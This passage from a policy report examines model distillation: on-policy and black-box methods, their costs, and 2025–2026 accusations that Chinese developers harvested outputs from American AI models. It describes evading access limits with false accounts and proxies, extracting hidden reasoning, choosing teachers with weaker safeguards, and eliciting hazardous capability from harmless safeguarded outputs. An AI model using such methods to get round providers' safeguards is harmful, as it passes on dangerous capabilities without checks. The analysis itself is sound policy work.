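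On-policy distillation gives the student much more information than learning only that an answer was wrong, and it saves computing power. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning on the same 8-billion-weight student. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and raised the student's score on a mathematics contest from 55 to 67.6. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and raised the score from 55 to 74.4.

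On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, which an ordinary text-only API does not supply. A joint project could withhold them with little effect on most customers. But a developer could fine-tune a large student on the project's text, then use that model as the on-policy teacher for smaller ones, since it can see that model's probabilities. Developers already know how to do the second step. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the makers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation.

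### The teacher as judge

When the teacher returns only text, the developer needs another way to score the student's attempts. The simplest is to have the teacher grade them. The student writes several solutions to a problem, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-graded ones more likely. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) notes that this works but is expensive, because the developer has to keep sending requests throughout training.

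Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, avoided the repeated requests by training a critic, a second model that scores answers. They collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 prompts and trained the critic to score them above the student's responses, using this loss:

L = −log σ(D(teacher's response) − D(student's response))

D is the critic's score, and σ turns the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the critic scores the teacher's response 3 and the student's 1, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores them equally, the loss is about 0.69. Reinforcement learning then trains the student to earn higher scores, while the critic keeps learning to tell the student's responses from the teacher's. When Chi and colleagues stopped updating the critic, the student soon learned to get high scores by writing very long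 responses, without improving.

The largest student, with 14 billion weights, scored 52.1 for its chat responses, against 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat and 50.6 for the same student after ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the student had already scored 50 before any distillation, so the test could not show much difference between a small model and a frontier one. The scores therefore do not show that the student matched GPT-5-Chat on hard problems. More important for a joint project, even this kind of reinforcement learning needed no further output from the teacher after the first 200,000 responses.

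Commercial providers report that distillers use their models in these roles too, and their accounts fit the published methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer Zhipu used Claude to score and filter training data, to judge the outputs of its models, and to write tasks with solutions and tests. Tests are especially useful because the developer can run them repeatedly without paying for another exchange. In a February 2026 letter to a US House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI says Chinese developers have moved from collecting reasoning traces to longer procedures that include making synthetic data, cleaning it and training on preferences between answers.

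### What the exchanges cost

The cost of collecting the outputs depends on the number of exchanges, their length and the price per token. At an assumed price of $20 per million output tokens, a developer who collects 100,000 reasoning traces of 8,000 tokens each pays $16,000 for 800 million tokens. A set as large as the final one that Guha and colleagues built, with 1.2 million examples, would cost $192,000 at the same length and price. These figures leave out the smaller charge for the prompts.

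Using the teacher as a judge adds to the cost. Suppose the student makes four attempts at each of 100,000 problems, each attempt is 8,000 tokens long, and the teacher writes a 500-token assessment of each attempt. If the teacher's owner charges $4 per million tokens for reading, the developer pays $12,800 for the teacher to read the attempts and $4,000 for the assessments. One round of practice would cost $16,800, about as much as the original traces, and ten rounds would cost $168,000.

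The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported was far bigger, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, which it attributes to Alibaba. If each response had 5,000 tokens, the campaign produced about 755 billion tokens, worth about $15 million at $20 per million. This is a rough estimate, since Anthropic does not give the length of the exchanges. Multi-step tasks also require long inputs, which would raise the bill, while discounts or stolen payment details would lower it.

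Even $15 million is a small part of EFAI's initial funding and less than Toner's figure for the cost of training a leading model. A determined government could afford to distill on this scale, though a university group might not be able to.

### What the developer still needs

A developer needs a good base model as well as cheap exchanges with the teacher to make a frontier model. On-policy training in particular only works if the student can already write reasonable attempts. Thinking Machines Lab says its version improves the student's choice among things it might already say, and helps little when the student gives the right words almost no probability. For this reason, developers usually fine-tune on the teacher's text first.

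The developer also needs chips and skilled people, although fine-tuning takes far less computing power than pretraining a large base model. Much of the engineers' work is choosing data, running experiments and finding out why a run failed, and the teacher model can do some of this. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used it to help build environments for reinforcement learning. If a joint project's models were good at programming, anyone with access could get the same help, so even developers who never trained on the models' answers could use them to build more capable models.

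Finally, the developer needs a way to tell whether the student has improved. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work showing that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. Chi and colleagues found that their fine-tuned student shared more phrases with GPT-5-Chat than the one trained with a critic but received lower scores. To avoid mistaking memorization or overfitting for progress, Guha and colleagues removed training examples that resembled their test questions and kept some tests back until the end. A developer without good tests of its own could spend millions of dollars on exchanges and get a model that only sounds like the teacher.

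## What is DeepSeek alleged to have done, and what has been alleged since?

OpenAI first accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025. Since then, American companies and government agencies have made similar accusations against seven other Chinese developers, and the largest campaign they describe is Alibaba's. Nearly all the figures come from the accusers' own records, which outsiders cannot inspect.

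### OpenAI's first claims and DeepSeek's account of R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million, which convinced many people that frontier models could be cheap. Within days, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, but did not publish the evidence.

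DeepSeek gives a different account. Its R1 paper says the model learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers. According to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*, the company has also said that it trained V3 on naturally occurring web text and did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI. *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025 along with the referees' questions. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

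These statements don't rule out every kind of distillation. DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages it collected contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned from those models without DeepSeek querying them. The denials also cover only OpenAI's models, and later accusations involve Claude, Gemini and Grok too. In DeepSeek's favour, OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning traces from customers when DeepSeek was training R1, so DeepSeek could not have got them simply by paying for access.

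### The February 2026 disclosures

OpenAI made a fuller complaint on 12 February 2026 in a letter to the US House Select Committee on China. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. The same month, Google reported a campaign against its Gemini models, which Lawfare puts at 100,000 queries.

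Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February. It reported more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share was less than 1 per cent of the total but could still be useful, since Guha and colleagues improved a small model considerably with 31,600 well-chosen examples.

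According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to produce reasoning on many kinds of task and to grade answers, which would help with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude write alternatives to politically sensitive questions that Chinese censors would accept, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on programming and on agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

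Anthropic said it was highly confident in all three attributions. It relied on internet addresses, the technical details attached to requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same actors. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. This is stronger evidence than similar-sounding answers alone, but Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records.

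According to Just Security, the February disclosures made clear that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That conclusion goes further than the disclosures support. If Anthropic is right, Chinese developers collected a large amount of material, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much it improved their models.

### Washington and Beijing respond

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that foreign actors, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his claim that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection". According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios also complained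 that distillation could remove safeguards that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

A State Department cable about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax then asked American diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. Dawn reports that the cable was also meant to warn about the risks of using models distilled from American ones, so the accusations had become part of an effort to discourage other countries from using Chinese AI.

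The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and TechRadar quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". The Straits Times reports that in private meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but told US Commerce Department officials they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

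Meanwhile, in a June letter, Anthropic had accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, a much larger company, and its Qwen laboratory of running a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges, nearly twice the total for all three developers in February. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Anthropic said such campaigns could help China match the abilities of the company's Mythos Preview model sooner. Alibaba did not answer the newspaper's request for comment.

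The main rebuttal in the article comes from Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime. He attributes the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and points out that AI companies everywhere use distillation. Anthropic agrees that the practice is widespread but objects to developers who use false accounts and break its terms, which Tian's point doesn't address. Tian is also connected to the dispute through SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distilling Claude in September.

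### The joint advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on 8 September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, which is the name Zhipu uses outside China. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* goes through the accusations one company at a time:

- The agencies say DeepSeek has run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024.
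- They accuse Moonshot of collecting millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025.
- Alibaba allegedly distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models.
- MiniMax allegedly collected reasoning traces and material for reinforcement learning.
- In the agencies' account, StepFun copied reasoning and programming skills in late 2025 and early 2026.
- They say Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026.

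CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that DeepSeek allegedly used four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT, and Grok 4 to make synthetic training data for R1 and another model. That would be hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's description of how it trained R1. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, six months after R1 came out, so Grok 4 cannot have helped train the original R1. The list covers both DeepSeek models together, so it doesn't show which systems contributed to which model, or how much.

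The agencies also say that the $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek got by distillation. DeepSeek had said from the start that the figure covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The agencies' point is a reason not to treat $5.6 million as the full cost of a frontier model, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek misstated the cost of the run.

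The agencies also say Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. Kratsios had made the same accusation about Fable 5 during the summer, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's evidence. In its September report, Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. The agencies may know something that Anthropic did not see or did not publish, or they may have counted requests that reached Fable through another company's service. The public record doesn't settle the matter. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot said in July that it had not created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said then that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

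The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which, as The Next Web points out, doesn't mean that Beijing directed them. Reuters' review of Chinese documents, reported by The Straits Times, is consistent with this. A policy package that eight Chinese agencies published in January supports distillation for use in manufacturing, but the documents contain no instruction to companies to distil American models. One person familiar with the discussions said that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins. The developers would have had less need to ask if they had been acting on government orders.

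Three agencies' endorsement strengthens the accusations, but perhaps less than it appears to. The American companies hold the records of requests to their models, so the agencies probably relied on the companies for much of the detail. Where they did, the advisory repeats the companies' evidence without independently confirming it. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

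### Anthropic's September report

Anthropic's report of the same month contains the largest figures. It covers campaigns the company found after its February post, and Anthropic again claims high confidence in the attributions. The table compares the two disclosures, with daily averages calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count | Average per day |
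|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |
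| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total given | not applicable | not applicable |
| SenseTime | none | no total given | not applicable | not applicable |

The September totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, of which Alibaba accounts for four-fifths. But the totals cover such different periods that they are a poor way to rank the companies. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, yet DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests per day during the fortnight that Anthropic measured.

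The two figures for Alibaba also cover different periods. News of the June letter appeared on 25 June, so its 28.8 million exchanges cannot include any from July. At the average rate in the September report, Alibaba would have sent about 90 million requests between the start of May and 25 June. The letter's figure may be lower because it covered only a few weeks, because Alibaba sent far more requests afterwards, or because Anthropic linked more accounts to the company as it investigated. Anthropic says Alibaba used two main pools of false accounts and quickly moved to the second when Anthropic closed the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts. That could explain why a later investigation found more. The two periods probably overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.

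The exchanges also can't all have become new training examples. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and says Zhipu used most of them to clean material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for help with its own AI research. Requests for cleaning or research help don't each give the developer a new worked solution.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 false accounts. It saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning traces from them for training. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and other electronics, saved conversations that people had held with its own MiMo models and later replayed them to Claude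 to produce better answers for training.

These cases changed what Anthropic could learn about the people behind the requests. It found that the relayed material included working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage that it believes came from a user linked to the Chinese military. A joint project whose answers reached the public through another company could likewise end up serving people it had never approved, including people in states it had excluded.

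The advisory and Anthropic's report together name eight companies. Both name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu, while only Anthropic names Xiaomi and SenseTime, and only the agencies name StepFun. The lists may differ because they cover different models and periods. Anthropic reported on campaigns against Claude that it had found since February 2026. The agencies considered several American companies' models and went back to late 2024, and most of StepFun's alleged activity took place before Anthropic's period began. A company's absence from one list is therefore weak evidence that it did nothing.

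ByteDance, the large Chinese developer that owns TikTok, is on neither list. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, writes that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result.

Nobody can give a complete count, because a developer can distil a model without sending it any requests. Anthropic says SenseTime, for example, bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from services that operated between Claude and its users. Anthropic also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy reseller, which sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers, plausibly, that MiniMax did this to collect customers' exchanges for training.

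### OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

On 30 September, OpenAI said it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI traced the activity back to 1 July and counted 16,000 suspicious requests from about 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but was not sure all the activity was related.

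*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the accusation as one of wide-scale distillation, but OpenAI's count of 16,000 requests is tiny compared with Anthropic's figures. OpenAI counted only requests that fitted one pattern for extracting hidden reasoning, and it called the attempts "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware. The figures therefore give little indication of how much reasoning Moonshot obtained, if any.

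OpenAI published no technical evidence for its attribution and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons. The evidence that the weakness was real is better. In early July, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The method stopped working after they reported it to the companies. Their paper, dated 10 August, shows that such a campaign was possible but not who ran one. Anthropic's claim that Moonshot used a similar method against Claude supports OpenAI's account, although both companies compete with Moonshot.

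### Claims since October

A more recent accusation rests on weaker evidence. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes a late October report in The Information, which cited people with direct knowledge. They said DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to train their latest models, an upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. They also said the two companies had turned to OpenAI because Anthropic had made Claude harder to distil. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI had not confirmed the story, and nobody had published technical records to support it.

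OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September. If the story is true, the two developers collected Astra's answers and trained on them within weeks of its release. Anthropic's account of MiniMax quickly switching to a new Claude model makes that speed believable, but it doesn't prove the story.

The Reuters investigation that The Straits Times published in November is different because its evidence comes largely from the developers themselves. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers said they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training examples in various foreign languages, improved and graded the results, and then trained smaller Qwen models on them. The researchers had no obvious reason to invent this, and their paper shows that Alibaba openly trained Qwen models on American models' outputs more than a year before Anthropic's letter. But the documents Reuters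 found don't prove that Alibaba ran thousands of false accounts.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

The accusers all have something to gain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with the companies they accuse and can lose customers to their cheaper models. Anthropic also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. When Chinese developers do well, critics can argue that the restrictions don't work. Anthropic answers that much of this progress depends on distilling American models, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. The US government uses the same accusations in its dispute with Beijing over technology.

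These interests are a reason to demand evidence, but they don't make the accusations false. Anthropic admits that developers extracted reasoning it had tried to hide, and that Claude processed material for police surveillance in China without identifying it as such. A company inventing a story to win sympathy would have had little reason to include such embarrassing details. The accusations are also specific enough for the accused to challenge. Moonshot, for instance, could dispute the claim that it relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days by letting an outside auditor examine its records.

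The accused companies have said little in response. DeepSeek's statements concern OpenAI's models and the training of V3 and R1, so they don't answer Anthropic's claim about July 2026. Moonshot has denied distilling others' models to make Kimi K3. Other companies didn't respond to reporters' questions. They may have stayed silent because of guilt, legal caution or a belief that answering would prolong the story. Chinese officials and commentators have mostly attacked the accusers' motives or defended distillation in general.

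Some doubts remain about who sent particular requests. Anthropic found that some accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If several developers buy access from the same proxy reseller, an investigator could easily attribute one developer's requests to another. Anthropic says it uses other signs to tell the developers apart, but outsiders cannot judge how often it is wrong. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that establish the alleged campaigns.

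Several Chinese developers probably distilled American models on a large scale, against the owners' rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported campaigns, the published papers show that Chinese researchers valued the method, and independent researchers confirmed one of the alleged weaknesses. The exact totals and each company's share of the exchanges are much less certain. The claim about DeepSeek's original R1 is weaker still, since the public evidence doesn't show how much of its training, if any, used outputs that DeepSeek had deliberately collected from American models.

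A joint project would often need better evidence than this. To withdraw a state's benefits because a laboratory there had distilled its models, the project would have to persuade other governments that the laboratory did it, and perhaps that the state had allowed it. On the state's role, the American agencies said only that Beijing was probably aware. Unless a treaty made states responsible for what their companies do, the state could admit the distillation and still deny breaking any promise.

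## How much capability passes through outputs?

How much a student learns from a teacher's outputs depends on what the teacher does better. If the teacher knows more facts, its answers on other subjects pass on very few of them. A modest number of examples can improve the student a great deal, however, if the teacher is better at working through problems. Researchers have measured both effects, but mostly with small students that were far behind their teachers. The outside developers who would matter most to a joint project already have strong models, and there is much less public evidence about them.

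### The early imitation models

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned freely available models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. The makers of one, Vicuna, claimed 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion weights on 300,000 to 150 million tokens. Much of this text came from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, so the researchers could collect it without sending OpenAI any requests.

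About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70 per cent of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the students did no better than the base models they came from, and sometimes did worse, however much data the researchers added. When the researchers asked about two methods of reinforcement learning, the best student copied the layout of ChatGPT's answer, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject could easily have missed the error.

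In a second experiment, Gudibande and colleagues focused on factual questions about the subjects of Wikipedia articles. They gave ChatGPT ten questions with answers and had it write 6,000 similar ones. Student models trained on these examples improved greatly at such questions and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. Training on 100,000 general answers had not improved results on the same test.

The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had learned far more during pretraining than the base models had, and that a set of answers about a thousandth the size of the pretraining data could not make up the difference. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding answers. Copying ChatGPT's full range of abilities would take a data set much closer in size to those used for pretraining, and the researchers weren't sure that anyone could collect one or would find it worth the effort.

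### What reasoning traces changed

Two results from early 2025 made distillation look much more powerful. In the first, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 examples from R1. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small model trained this way went from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a popular mathematics test. The second was s1, a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 reasoning traces.

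A thousand traces cannot contain much mathematics that the base model has never seen. They more plausibly teach it to make better use of what it learned in pretraining, by writing out the steps and checking them before it answers. This is consistent with the 2023 findings, in which Gudibande and colleagues' student models improved at the task their training examples covered. DeepSeek's student models were likewise trained on worked reasoning and then tested on problems that required it. The base models of 2025 were also much better, so they had more knowledge to apply when reasoning this way.

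Neither result shows where the gains level off. Guha and colleagues' student model, for instance, improved considerably with more examples. A developer can therefore get something useful from very few exchanges and still have good reason to collect many more.

Distillation can also replace part of pretraining. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well a student performs when a given amount of computing power is divided in various ways between training the teacher and training the student. A developer who has no teacher and wants only one student gets a better result from ordinary pretraining. If a teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student up to a certain computing budget, which is higher for larger students.

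Someone with access to a joint project's models has a teacher that the project has already paid to train. This should therefore help most when a developer has too little computing power for the size of model it wants, as is roughly the case for Chinese developers under American chip controls. Distillation on this scale needs far more text than fine-tuning does. At $20 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $20 million, which a government could afford. But a project with a short list of approved customers could hardly miss such a large order.

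### What hidden reasoning adds

OpenAI ran an internal study to measure how much more cybersecurity skill a student model gains from hidden reasoning traces than from visible answers. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), it trained two versions of the same pretrained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer normally sees. The other learned from the exact reasoning traces.

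Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that, after fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. The advantage shrank when OpenAI trained both students further with reinforcement learning. OKDiario reports that the student trained on exact traces stayed ahead only when both had the largest amount of computing power tested, and that the other student did better when they had less. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the traces could limit the transfer of skills useful in cyberattacks.

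This is some evidence for hiding the traces, but also a warning against relying on that alone, because a student trained only on the outputs customers see could beat one also trained on the hidden reasoning, at least under some conditions. The visible outputs may already have carried most of the useful skill, or reinforcement learning may have supplied it to both students. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because both students had learned from the teacher. It measures what the hidden reasoning adds, but a joint project would also need to know how much a student gains from the ordinary answers that every customer receives.

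### Anthropic's claims about uplift

In a September 2026 report, Anthropic said its own research had found that distillation could give "significant uplift" (a large gain in ability) in programming, data analysis, logical reasoning and agentic work, with fewer exchanges than the detected campaigns had collected. The report gives no figures for these findings and does not describe the experiments. "Fewer" is also hard to interpret, because the campaigns for which Anthropic gives totals ranged from about 400,000 exchanges to 151 million.

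The claim is believable for reasoning and programming, where Guha and colleagues got large gains from tens of thousands of examples. It is harder to check for agentic work, because Guha, Chi and their colleagues tested only tasks that a model can complete in a single response. An agent may have to recover from its own mistakes over hundreds of steps, so good examples might help less than they do with maths problems. They might also help more, since examples of long tasks done well are harder to find elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell which is true without Anthropic's data.

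### Dangerous capabilities

Anthropic's other claim, which matters more for safety, is that distilling a frontier model can help a student model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to distillation passing on general reasoning, which a model uses in nearly every task. If so, a project's model could refuse every question about pathogens and still make a student model better at biology.

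Better reasoning learned through distillation could improve a strong base model's answers even in subjects that the training examples never mention, because a model trained on the scientific literature may have knowledge that it cannot yet use well. The 2023 experiments seem to be evidence against this, since Gudibande and colleagues' student models gained nothing in subjects that their data barely covered. But those students started from weak base models and were trained on ordinary chat answers.

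Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) published evidence of a related effect in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They fine-tuned open-weight models on harmless answers from safeguarded frontier models, then tested the resulting models on hazardous chemistry. Fine-tuning closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the open-weight base model and a frontier model without safeguards. For example, if the base model had scored 30 on a test and the unrestricted model 80, the fine-tuned model would have scored about 50. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, so the study isn't independent of the company, but other researchers can examine its methods.

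The safeguards failed to prevent this because they judge each request and response separately, and each answer was acceptable by itself. Kaunismaa and colleagues also found that students gained more from more capable teachers and from more data. A joint project's models would probably be the most capable in the world, so their harmless answers might pass on more capability than those of today's models.

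About 60 per cent of the gap remained, however, and a higher test score is not the same as the ability to make a weapon. Anthropic says in its September report that tests in a controlled environment give only ambiguous evidence about dangerous uses of AI in biology. That caution applies equally to student models and the models Anthropic sells.

The teacher's safeguards don't pass to the student, so the student's developer has to add new ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that companies have released distilled models without safeguards that match the models' abilities, and names Zhipu as an example.

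According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distill cybersecurity skills directly while preparing its GLM 5.3 model. Its researchers made hacking exercises from public records of software flaws, had another American company's best model solve them and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. They had first tried Anthropic's Fable model, but its safeguards made the results worse. Anthropic says they chose the other two models because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Strong safeguards can therefore protect a skill when the distiller has to ask for it directly. They help much less if, as Kaunismaa and colleagues found, harmless answers can also improve the skill.

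### Distillation and the gap with American models

Small experiments can't show how much distillation has helped the large Chinese developers, and observers disagree. Anthropic claims that the rapid advances of the laboratories it accuses "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Toner doubts that distillation is the main cause, credits Chinese scientists and engineers with genuine innovation, and thinks distillation lets developers speed up or skip some stages of training. According to The Straits Times, the benefit is more limited, because distillation preserves selected skills in smaller, cheaper models but doesn't remove the need for advanced computing power.

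The White House's April memo took a position between these. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation let foreign developers release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Gudibande and colleagues' results with crowd workers show how a model can appear better than it is. Kratsios also called distillation a "fragile foundation" for foreign developers' abilities, because American companies would get better at preventing it. But better prevention would affect only future models, since a distilled model keeps what it has already learned.

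The amount of material collected suggests at least a substantial opportunity for capability to pass through outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that two of the campaigns Anthropic described in February, mainly MiniMax's, yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is at least 1,000 times as much as Gudibande and colleagues' largest data set, so developers may have made the enormous effort that seemed doubtful in 2023. It is also 7 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens used to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open model. The article's author, who helped build Olmo 3, thought a set ten times as large would be very reasonable, so a developer could probably use much of this material.

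Even so, Interconnects calls quantity a crude measure of the effect. Researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs, for unexpected reasons, and fitting another model's answers into an existing training process takes skill. A laboratory that gains a lot from a hundred billion tokens probably has good engineers, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the tokens rather than the engineers.

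Hindustan Times adds that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This suggests that their training data included American models' outputs, but those outputs could have come from ordinary web pages, as DeepSeek says some of those in V3's training data did. This evidence doesn't show that the outputs made the Chinese models more capable.

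The most common measure of the result is the lag, the time Chinese developers take to match the best American models. Since most of them publish their weights, it is also a rough measure of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In its report on V4, quoted in Uren (2026), *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, DeepSeek puts the model about three to six months behind. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. If both estimates are right, distillation may shorten the lag by nearly three to six months.

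Khan's estimate of a few months, if correct, would be enough to matter, because MacAskill wants a joint project to be able to pause for about that long. But it is one analyst's judgment, and the lag has many causes. Chinese developers also learn from published research and from one another's open-weight models. According to Hindustan Times, more than half the world's leading AI researchers, judging by papers at a major conference, are of Chinese origin, although many of them may work in America. Chip shortages lengthen the lag. Uren reports that DeepSeek delayed V4 considerably after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and a Chinese technology blogger said the model was limited to text because of shortages of money and computing power. The lag could therefore stay at six months even if distillation helped Chinese developers a great deal, because chip controls could be setting them back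 by as much.

Release timing also affects the apparent lag. If an American company spends three months testing a model before releasing it, a Chinese model released in the meantime will seem closer to the frontier than it is. Test scores can mislead too, because a developer can distil the skills that popular tests measure while its model remains far behind in others.

Recent changes could provide a better test. Anthropic said in October that, according to early evidence, new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation is as important as Khan thinks, the lag should grow in 2027. But the developers can keep training on saved exchanges, and two of them have reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead. Washington also announced further chip restrictions on 16 November, according to the Straits Times, so a larger lag could be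 attributed to either the restrictions or the loss of data.

### What a controlled estimate would need

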